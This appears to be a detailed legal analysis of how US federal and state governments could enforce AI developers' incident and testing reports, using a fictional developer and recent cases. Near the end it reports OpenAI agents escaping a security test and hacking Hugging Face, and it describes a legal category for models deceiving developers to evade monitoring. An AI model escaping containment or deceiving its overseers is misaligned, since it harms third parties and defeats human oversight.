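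The government doesn't have to take all these steps in order. Willfully ignoring the survey is already a crime, so prosecutors could skip the subpoena. Another section of the DPA lets the government ask a court for an injunction as soon as it believes that someone "is about to engage" in a violation. If Larkspur announced that it would never answer, the Justice Department could sue before the deadline. The injunction would probably only order Larkspur to answer the survey. It would not stop the training run, because training the model isn't the violation.

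"Willfully" usually means that a person knew the conduct was unlawful. An employee who forgot the deadline would not have committed a crime, but an executive who read the survey, asked a lawyer whether it was compulsory and then threw it away might have.

The $10,000 figure, which Congress raised from $1,000 in 1992, is also misleading for a company because a general sentencing law sets higher maximum fines for most federal crimes. For an offense that carries up to a year in prison, an organization can usually be fined up to $200,000 or twice what it gained from the crime. Section 705 contains no exemption from that law, so the maximum for Larkspur is probably $200,000, unless prosecutors could prove that it gained a large amount by not reporting.

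It is unclear whether the government has ever prosecuted anyone for refusing to answer an industrial survey. No such case seems to be well known, though a small one could easily have escaped notice. Prosecution would usually be an odd choice for BIS, because it wants the answers, and it would get them through a subpoena and a court order rather than a conviction.

Contempt is the more serious threat because section 705 sets no maximum for it. In 2023 a federal judge held Twitter in contempt for missing the deadline to comply with a search warrant. The fine started at $50,000 and doubled daily, so Twitter owed $350,000 after three days. Two weeks of delay would have cost it about $819 million. A judge might impose smaller or slower-growing fines on a company that did not answer a survey, but even a very rich company could not ignore fines that doubled daily for long.

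A company that refuses to report could still keep information from BIS until it is no longer useful. The DPA sets no deadline for the Justice Department to act or for a judge to rule, and a contested case could take months. Larkspur could have trained and released its model by the time a judge ordered it to describe its plans.

If the DPA expires on December 11, the government could still sue or prosecute a company for earlier violations, including refusals to report. This authority comes from the same section that provides for injunctions.

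### Fines that Commerce can impose itself

Commerce lists its maximum civil penalties in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. A company that fails to provide information to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the Commerce office that collects statistics on international investment, risks a penalty of between $5,911 and $59,114. The list has no entry for the DPA, so a company does not risk a civil penalty for ignoring a DPA survey about national defense.

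Export law is much stricter. Failing to comply with a reporting requirement is a violation in itself, under U.S. Code's *Penalties*. Commerce can respond with:

- a fine of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater
- the loss of an export license
- a ban on exporting controlled items.

The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The statute set the dollar figure at $250,000, as OpenJurist shows, and inflation adjustments have since raised it. These amounts normally rise every January, but they did not in 2026. Vought (2026) told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that the 2025 government shutdown had prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October price data needed for the adjustment. The freeze covers export penalties, according to Baker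 McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026).

Willful violations of either law are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. BIS's export agents can carry firearms, execute warrants and make arrests, but they need the Justice Department to prosecute.

A civil case can stay inside the executive branch from the accusation to the fine. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings* sets out the steps:

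1. BIS sends the company a charging letter, which describes the alleged violation and the possible penalties.
2. The company has 30 days to answer. If it doesn't, the judge treats the accusations as true. If it wants a hearing, it has to request one in writing with its answer.
3. An administrative law judge, who works for the executive branch and not the courts, hears the case. There is no jury, and the usual courtroom rules of evidence don't apply.
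4. The judge recommends a decision. The two sides have 12 days to respond and another eight to reply to each other.
5. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security has 30 days from receiving the recommendation to accept, change or reject it.

The process should take no more than a year, though the judge can extend it. Many companies would rather settle. A company that loses can seek whatever review the law allows in federal court.

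The last step is the most awkward for a company because the Under Secretary heads BIS, supervises the people who bring the case, and can overrule the judge who heard it. This arrangement is common in American agencies, and the Under Secretary has to work from the record created at the hearing. But a developer that had argued publicly with BIS would reasonably worry about getting a fair decision.

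IEEPA's penalty section doesn't prescribe a hearing like this. If Commerce finished its rule on cloud companies' foreign customers, it could set a different procedure for fines.

### Does the company have a right to a jury?

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases, and in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that this right applies in some cases where the government seeks fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined a hedge fund manager for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court reasoned that civil penalties are meant to punish, which traditionally only courts with juries did, and that securities fraud closely resembles the fraud that juries have judged for centuries. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes.

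The Court limited the reach of *Jarkesy* on June 4, 2026, in *FCC v. AT&T*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four phone companies a total of about $196 million over their handling of customers' location data. AT&T and Verizon argued that *Jarkesy* entitled them to a jury trial before the agency could fine them. They lost 8–1, and even the dissenter, Justice Thomas, agreed with the majority about the Seventh Amendment.

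The difference was that the SEC could collect unpaid fines directly, for example by garnishing wages, while the FCC can't, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. If a phone company refuses to pay, the Justice Department has to sue within five years and prove the whole case again to a jury. Until then the company owes no interest, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid fine against it. The justices regarded an FCC fine order as only a statement of the agency's views, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026).

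BIS's export fines look more like the SEC's than the FCC's. For up to a year, Commerce can make payment a condition of keeping export licenses, so a company that refuses to pay may lose its licenses before any jury hears its case. BIS therefore can't safely rely on the FCC ruling.

The government can instead argue that the Seventh Amendment doesn't cover cases about "public rights". The Supreme Court has never fully defined these, but they include foreign commerce, which export controls clearly regulate. Failing to file a report also has no obvious equivalent in common law. These arguments would probably protect a BIS fine for failing to report, though the Court said in *Jarkesy* that the exception should be applied with care. A fine for a false report would be more vulnerable, since lying in a report is much closer to traditional fraud.

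The DPA avoids the problem because it has no civil fines. Someone criminally charged with willfully refusing to answer a survey would have a right to a jury trial. A judge can order a company to answer and impose contempt fines to make it comply without a jury, because the fines are meant to obtain the information and the company can stop them by providing it.

Congress could not rely on the foreign commerce exception to add civil fines for failing to meet domestic AI reporting requirements. Copying the FCC's procedure would be safer. The agency could investigate and propose a fine, but a developer could refuse to pay and wait for a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service points out that this gives the Justice Department more control, since it could decline to sue even if the agency had found a violation. That discretion could benefit a developer with friends in the White House.

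### False reports

Lying in a report is usually a more serious crime than not sending one. The federal false-statements law, section 1001 of title 18, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully tell the government something false about a matter within its jurisdiction, if the lie is material (capable of influencing a decision). An individual can get up to five years in prison, and a company can be fined up to $500,000.

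This law applies even to voluntary reports. Suppose Larkspur's security team has recorded two agents escaping from a test, and an executive who knows this tells NIST that no agents escaped. The executive may have committed a crime, even though Larkspur did not have to contact NIST. An honest mistake or an estimate that later turned out to be wrong would not be a crime.

Staying silent generally does not violate section 1001 if a company has no duty to speak. The law does cover concealing a fact through a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts usually require a legal duty to disclose that fact. In late 2026 a developer could avoid the risk of a false statement by saying nothing, which gave cautious lawyers another reason to recommend silence. The task force's November advice about leniency could not change the statute.

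Export law separately prohibits false or misleading statements, and it requires a company to update its statements to Commerce when the facts change. If Larkspur tells BIS in a license application that it stores a model's weights in one secure building, then moves them in August, it must immediately notify Commerce in writing, even if the original statement was true. A conviction under section 1001 can also lead to an export ban of up to 10 years, according to BIS's *Penalties*.

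### Breaking a voluntary promise

The September accord has no penalties, but a company that breaks a public promise may violate consumer protection law. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

The FTC would have a good case if Larkspur advertised that an independent auditor checks its safety controls but had no auditor. Its case would be weaker if Larkspur had only signed a document at the White House, because the FTC would have to show that customers relied on the document or were likely to. It would have almost no case about an unreported incident if Larkspur had never promised to report incidents, and the accord doesn't seem to require companies to report them.

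Even if the FTC wins, it usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Most cases end in an order that requires the company to change its behavior. A company that violates the order can be fined up to $53,088 per violation, and each day the violation continues can count separately. Facebook agreed to a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order.

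The obvious way to avoid all this is to promise less. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. That is sensible legal advice, but it means that stricter enforcement could lead companies to make fewer commitments.

Losing government business is a more direct threat to some developers. An agency can end a contract if the supplier breaks a reporting clause, and it can exclude a company from federal contracts for serious misconduct, usually for up to three years. If Larkspur knowingly billed the government while hiding a breach that affected whether it should be paid, the False Claims Act could also make it pay three times the government's loss, plus up to $28,619 for each false claim. But breaking the accord would not by itself violate a contract that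 didn't mention it.

Public pressure has already produced some information, such as Google's disclosure of the Gemini hacking incidents after a newspaper asked about them. Pressure from Congress is likely to increase in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, and WilmerHale expects them to use subpoenas. Defying a committee's subpoena can lead to a contempt vote, after which the Justice Department would, in practice, decide whether to prosecute.

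### One missed report, under each route

Suppose Larkspur earns $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, and deliberately skips one quarterly report. Assume that each law in the table validly required the report. The fines below are the maximums for a company, excluding higher amounts based on a transaction or on the company's gain.

| Route | Largest fine | Time Larkspur needs to earn it | Longest prison term for an executive |
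|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, figure in section 705 | $10,000 | 43 seconds | 1 year |
| DPA, with the general sentencing law | $200,000 | 14 minutes | 1 year |
| Export law, civil | $374,474 | 27 minutes | None |
| IEEPA, civil | $377,700 | 27 minutes | None |
| Export law or IEEPA, criminal | $1 million | 72 minutes | 20 years |
| Broken promise, first FTC case | Usually nothing | – | None |
| Broken FTC order, 90 days late | $4.8 million | 5.7 hours | None |

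If Larkspur sent a false report instead, the maximum penalty under section 1001 would be a $500,000 fine, equal to 36 minutes of its revenue, and five years in prison.

None of these fines would deter Larkspur by itself. The $10,000 fine might be less than the cost of the report. By BIS's estimate for its 2024 rule, each quarterly report would take about 83 hours if 15 companies reported, or $12,500 at $150 an hour. The civil fine under export law is 30 times that cost, but if BIS pursued only one missed report in 30, the average fine per missed report would be about the cost of writing one. A company with an embarrassing test result to hide would have a stronger reason to skip the report.

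The transaction rule could change the result if Larkspur also rented out computing and the missing report was about a foreign customer's $50 million contract. Commerce might then seek a fine of $100 million under IEEPA, equal to five days of Larkspur's revenue. Larkspur would answer that the violation was the failure to report, not the contract, which seems a fair argument if the contract was legal.

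Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders as they can a fine. The DPA's one-year maximum sentence would probably deter an open refusal, even if prosecution was unlikely, since few general counsels would advise a chief executive to risk prison by refusing to answer a questionnaire. It would be less likely to deter vague or incomplete answers, because it is hard to prove that anyone acted willfully. The same is true of the longer sentences for export crimes and false statements.

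A court order backed by daily fines should work on a company of any size, though slowly. An export ban would also be a strong deterrent if Larkspur runs its models in foreign data centers. BIS can impose a temporary ban of up to 180 days without a hearing, but it must show that the ban is necessary to prevent an imminent violation, and one late report would rarely be enough to show that.

An FTC case would matter mainly to a company already under an order. The cost of losing contracts depends on how much Larkspur sells to the government. If those sales are 5% of its revenue, a three-year exclusion could cost it about $1.1 billion, far more than any fine in the table. If it sells nothing to the government, the threat of exclusion gives it no reason to report.

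Larkspur would probably worry most about export controls, though they aren't formally a penalty for failing to report. The controls Commerce put on Anthropic's two models in June lasted 18 days. If Larkspur had to switch off models that bring in half its revenue for that long, it would lose $180 million. BIS would need a legal basis in export law for such an order, and a missed DPA survey would not provide one. But a company that had watched what happened in June might well send the report anyway.

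## How can a reporting rule be challenged?

A company that objects to a federal reporting rule can oppose it during the comment period, sue once the rule is final, or refuse to report and defend itself in court. The rule BIS proposed in 2024 would probably have survived most constitutional challenges, because companies would mainly have reported facts, which BIS promised to keep confidential. Challenges to its open-ended questions, or based on the limits of the Defense Production Act, would have been stronger. The voluntary schemes of 2026 are harder to challenge, because a court generally needs a legal duty or penalty to review.

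### Before the rule is final

Under section 709, the DPA's own rulemaking provision, the agency must publish the rule, allow at least 30 days for comments and answer them in writing. BIS allowed 30 days in 2024. An official can waive the comment period only for a temporary rule issued in urgent and compelling circumstances.

Comments can persuade the agency, and they can also support a later lawsuit. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar argued that computing thresholds may miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. If BIS had finalized the rule without responding, a developer could have cited that failure in court. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule largely because the agency had not properly answered one concern raised in the comments.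 Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below the threshold, which supports Omaar's first point.

Courts often refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised in the comments, so Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples, should submit its objections even if it expects BIS to ignore them. It would have to label any confidential material correctly. In 2024, BIS accepted a confidential version of a comment alongside a public one, but only if the confidential file's name began with "BC", according to the Federal Register. BIS would have published an unlabeled file, including any description of weaknesses in Larkspur's security.

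BIS classed the draft as significant, so the White House budget office would have reviewed the final version. Companies can ask to meet with the office during a review, which gives them a second chance to make arguments BIS has rejected. They can't sue if the office skips the review, because the order that created the process gives outsiders no enforceable rights.

The Paperwork Reduction Act gives companies another way to challenge a reporting rule. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies must ask for public comment and get the budget office's approval, which lasts up to three years. The budget office's regulations treat any rule of general application as covering at least ten, so BIS's rule would fall under the Act even though BIS expected it to cover between zero and 15 companies. The regulations also presume that a survey sent to most of an industry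 covers at least ten, so BIS would probably need approval even to question five frontier developers, if those five were most of the industry.

The Act protects a company that ignores an unapproved form from court orders as well as fines, and the company can raise this protection at any stage, even after prosecutors have charged it. But the Act doesn't cover an investigation of a particular company, so a subpoena in such a case might not need approval.

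BIS planned to use an existing approval for industrial surveys. Most surveys under that approval cover subjects such as employment, supply chains and finances, and some include "a few non-standard questions". Larkspur could argue that nearly every question about red-team tests is non-standard, and that an approval for separate surveys does not cover a permanent quarterly duty. It should make that argument to the budget office, because the Act bars courts from reviewing the office's decision to approve questions in a rule. The defense is weak once the form displays a valid number.

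### Suing over a final rule

Larkspur could challenge a final rule in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). To have standing, it would need to show that the rule injures it in a way the court can fix. A company that has to write the reports can easily show this.

An advocacy group that wanted more reporting would find it much harder to sue. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), a court can order an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action. The DPA allows BIS to survey AI developers but doesn't require it to, so nobody could have forced BIS to finish the 2024 rule.

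The dispute also has to be ripe, meaning ready for a court to decide. Larkspur would not have to break the rule first. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labeling rule before anyone enforced it, because they otherwise had to choose between costly compliance and the risk of prosecution.

The court can review only "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final when the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. The 2024 draft met neither condition, so a suit that autumn would have failed. A compulsory survey letter probably meets both, since it sets a deadline and willfully ignoring it is a crime, but a judge might prefer to wait until the government tries to enforce it.

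Larkspur's best argument against the 2024 rule would have been that the rule went beyond the DPA, especially after *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies' readings of statutes. It could also have argued that the rule was "arbitrary and capricious", for example because a threshold based on computing power burdens some developers and misses others with equally capable models. BIS would probably have won on that point if it had explained why an imperfect threshold was better than none.

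A lawsuit does not suspend the rule. To avoid reporting while the case is pending, Larkspur would have to ask for a preliminary injunction and show that it was likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The cost of each report, perhaps $12,500, would carry little weight with a judge. Losing a secret is a stronger argument because no court can undo the loss, but Larkspur would have to explain why BIS's promise of confidentiality was not enough.

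### Laws that limit review

Congress has exempted some national security rules from parts of the APA. The exemptions differ by statute, so a company's options for challenging a rule depend on which statute the government used to issue it.

| Law behind the rule | Must the agency take comments first? | Can a company sue under the APA? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Yes, except for urgent temporary rules | Yes |
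| IEEPA | Often not, if the agency relies on the foreign affairs exception | Yes |
| Export Control Reform Act | No | No |

DPA rules are exempt from the APA's rulemaking sections but not from its sections on judicial review. Companies lose little from the exemption, because section 709 of the DPA also requires an opportunity for public comment.

The APA also exempts rules involving a "military or foreign affairs function" from its comment requirement, but this exemption does not stop anyone from suing over the finished rule. The exemption would be hard to apply to a report from Larkspur about a data center in Ohio, and BIS did not claim it in 2024. It could matter more for rules about foreign customers or exports. In March 2025 the State Department declared that all federal efforts to control the transfer of technology and data across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Courts don't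 have to accept that declaration, and some have required evidence that taking comments would harm foreign relations.

Rules issued under the export statute are the hardest to challenge. The statute removes both the comment requirement and review under the APA, so a company can't challenge an export rule in court just for being unreasonable. It can still bring constitutional claims, or argue that Commerce acted completely outside its powers. The second kind of claim rarely succeeds, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass". In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company tried to get off Commerce's export blacklist, and the D.C. Circuit held that it would have to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific command in the statute. If BIS attached reporting conditions to export licenses, developers would find them much harder to overturn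 than the same questions in a DPA survey.

### Constitutional arguments

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made large social media platforms report to the state on how they define and handle hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The court held that these reporting requirements were probably unconstitutional because they forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce those parts of the law.

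The government would reply that an AI report is different because it is factual and confidential. The government's best precedent is *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), in which the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment firm's First Amendment objection to reporting its holdings to the SEC every quarter. The court stressed that the audience was the agency, not the public.

Keeping reports confidential might not protect a reporting rule from a First Amendment challenge in California, where several of the largest developers are based. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online companies write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful material. California argued that the reports were confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied because companies had to give opinions about potential harm.

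Under these rulings, BIS's questions about computing power and who holds a model's weights look safe. So do questions about test results, if they cover only what happened in a test. The part of the 2024 draft most open to challenge is its request for other information about "risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", because answering could require Larkspur to give its opinion of how dangerous its product is. A court could strike down that request and leave the other questions in place.

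The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, including searches of business records, but the government still has a lot of freedom to require reports from companies. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to do so if the inquiry is within their authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. In 1974, the Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions.

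Developers can cite two later cases. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotels' guest records on the spot, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law requiring Airbnb and a competitor to hand over data about their hosts every month, partly because it demanded so much data without any particular suspicion.

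The DPA partly satisfies *Patel*, because a judge can hear Larkspur's objections before ordering it to answer a survey. But prosecutors could charge Larkspur without first seeking such an order. BIS could fix this by letting companies object in writing and promising not to refer them for prosecution until a court had ruled.

Trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may have to pay for them if it takes them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could owe compensation for disclosing pesticide data that it had promised to keep secret. Giving data to an agency in confidence is not usually a taking, so this argument would not excuse Larkspur from reporting. Larkspur could seek compensation if BIS published its answers, but would probably get nothing if foreign hackers stole them from BIS.

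The argument works better against laws that require publication. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have revealed the ingredients of each cigarette brand. But a company needs to identify the trade secrets it would lose. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it. The judge found that xAI had explained in general terms why companies keep datasets secret, but had not identified any of its own trade secrets that the law would expose.

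Voluntary reports may have less protection than compulsory ones. Under *Monsanto*, a company that hands over data knowing the government may disclose it has no claim for compensation. A 2015 law protects some cybersecurity information that companies share, but when Trump signed the June 2026 testing order, that law was due to expire on September 30. Arnold & Porter pointed out that the pending expiration left it unclear which protections would apply to companies in the new framework.

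### Anthropic against the Defense Department

Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits are the best recent example of an AI developer challenging the federal government in court, though they concern military contracts rather than reporting.

The Defense Department had asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

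Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately because the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, as Lawfare explains. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

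| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of title 10, on defense procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| First ruling | March: designation suspended | April 8: designation stays in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: mostly for Anthropic | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |
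| Claim of retaliation for speech | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

Lin held in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 is about an adversary's covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms.

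The government's paperwork did not help its case. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo that it wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Defense regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the author was Emil Michael, the research under secretary, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The day after the designation became final, he emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal. (Michael is now designing the Super Intelligence Force's system for incident reports.)

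Lin canceled the designation instead of sending it back to the department to correct. She distinguished earlier cases in which the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors and left designations in force. If a court found only procedural errors in a reporting rule, a developer might similarly have to keep reporting while BIS corrected them.

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September the majority found no retaliation and held that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk because of its restrictions was reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote about the risk that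 an "overly constrained" model might shut down during a military operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

Both cases may still be open. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), but it is unclear whether the government has done so. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court does not seem to have decided by early December.

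A reporting rule that went through public comment would be easier to defend than these designations, because the agency would have recorded its reasons before deciding. A demand aimed at one company soon after it had criticized the government would be much more vulnerable, at least in San Francisco. A challenge can also be slow. The Washington case took 200 days to decide, and the designation was in force throughout. Larkspur could easily have to file two quarterly reports in that time.

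### Challenging a request

A developer has little to challenge in the June 2026 testing framework or the Super Intelligence Force's October statement on incidents, because neither imposes a legal duty that a court could set aside.

Lin's ruling gives companies one argument against such statements. The government claimed that Hegseth's announcement about contractors had no legal effect because he lacked the authority to make it. Lin held that it was final agency action anyway, because Hegseth had issued it in mandatory terms, effective immediately, and the department could enforce it by quietly denying contracts to companies that disobeyed. The task force's leaders similarly told developers that notification was "not optional".

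That argument would probably still fail against the October statement alone. Hegseth runs a department that signs contracts, while the task force coordinates other offices and might not count as an agency under the APA. Lin also required evidence of a final decision from each agency. She ruled against eight civilian agencies that had ordered their staff to stop using Anthropic's products, but in favor of five others, including Commerce, that had only taken preliminary steps. A developer would have a much better case if an agency canceled its contract because the developer hadn't reported an incident. The developer could then challenge the cancellation and use the statement as evidence of the agency's reason.

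The standard clause denying enforceable rights stops a company from suing to enforce an executive order's terms. If officials kept Larkspur's model for 45 days, for instance, Larkspur could not sue to enforce the June order's 30-day limit. But the clause does not protect an agency that violates a statute or the Constitution. Lin blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's directive even though Trump was not a defendant.

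The judge rejected Anthropic's broader claim that Trump had no power to issue the directive. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), an argument that a president exceeded his authority under a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim, and Anthropic had mentioned the relevant statutes only in passing. A company challenging an AI order would do better to sue the agency and cite the particular law the agency broke.

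### What politicians can do

A new president can revoke a reporting order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. Repealing a final rule takes longer because the agency normally has to propose the repeal, take comments and explain why it changed its position, though it can stop enforcing the rule much sooner.

Congress can cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Both chambers have to pass a resolution, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate if the Senate acts within a limited period. The president can veto the resolution. If it becomes law, the agency can't issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. Rules issued in the last months of a congressional session get a new review period in the next one. If BIS had rushed to issue its AI rule in December 2024, the new Republican Congress could have canceled it in 2025 and prevented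 a later administration from reviving it.

The Act also applies to some documents that courts can't easily review. In 2018 Congress used it to cancel a consumer protection agency's nonbinding guidance on car loans. It might therefore apply to a voluntary AI framework, though probably not to the executive order behind it, because the president is not an agency.

The incoming Democratic majorities would struggle to use the Act against the Trump administration because they could not override a veto on their own. WilmerHale, which represents Anthropic against the Defense Department, reported that Democrats would hold 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats after the November elections. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 34 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans.

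Funding limits are harder for a president to refuse, because Congress puts them in the spending laws that keep the government open. Since late 2015, for example, Congress has repeatedly barred the SEC from spending money on a rule that would make companies disclose their political contributions. A similar limit could stop BIS from working on AI reports. It would normally last only as long as the spending law, so opponents of the rule would have to get it renewed each year.

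Congressional hearings can reveal how a reporting scheme works, though they can't cancel a rule. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask what CAISSI, Commerce's testing center, is doing now, and whether changes in its staff and leadership have affected its capacity and independence. It also expects questions about how the Defense Department's relationships with AI developers have influenced its purchasing. A committee could also demand the text of the August testing framework, which the White House has kept private.

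## How do state reporting laws fit with federal authority?

California, New York and Illinois have the only US laws that make frontier developers report AI incidents and let a government sue those that don't. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. All three would accept compliance with a suitable federal standard instead, but no federal standard seems to have qualified yet. The Trump administration has been trying to displace state AI laws since December 2025, so far with no visible effect on these three.

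### What the three laws require

The state duties come from California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025), the final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026), and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315; Illinois General Assembly). All three cover anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Unlike the 2024 BIS draft, they specify that later training stages such as reinforcement learning count towards that total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

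| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Office that receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
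| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Large developers must publish a safety framework from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |

California's start date comes from CalMatters (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

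Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the penalties in the table apply only to large developers. If a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model above the threshold failed to report an incident to California, the state could not seek these penalties.

The deadlines also start at different times. California counts from "discovering" the incident, so a company that investigates for a month before deciding what happened could argue that its 15 days had not yet begun. Illinois leaves much less room for that argument because it counts from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's text includes both that starting point and the developer's own determination that an incident has occurred, joined by "or", and leaves unclear which one controls.

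Suppose Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples, learns at 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, that it has had a reportable incident. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on March 4, and its report to California by March 16. If it misses all three deadlines and has no earlier violations, the penalties could reach $3 million, which Larkspur earns in 3.6 hours.

Large developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California collects these summaries and incident reports through an online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The public can also report incidents through the portal.

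New York and Illinois require a filing that California doesn't. From January, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement, which names its owners and contacts. If the statement is missing, the state office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, without going to court. For a full year without one, Larkspur would owe each state $365,000, or about 26 minutes of its revenue, plus any fees due.

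A developer can't easily avoid these laws by moving its headquarters. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws as written apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which is effectively every major frontier developer in the world.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. But according to GovAI, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

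SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which has to be one of four things:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
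- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behavior.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there is no report that anyone was hurt or that the damage approached $1 billion. The deception category comes closest to applying because it doesn't require an injury. However, an agent can escape through a software flaw without deceiving anyone, and OpenAI could have argued that the test was designed to bring out such behavior.

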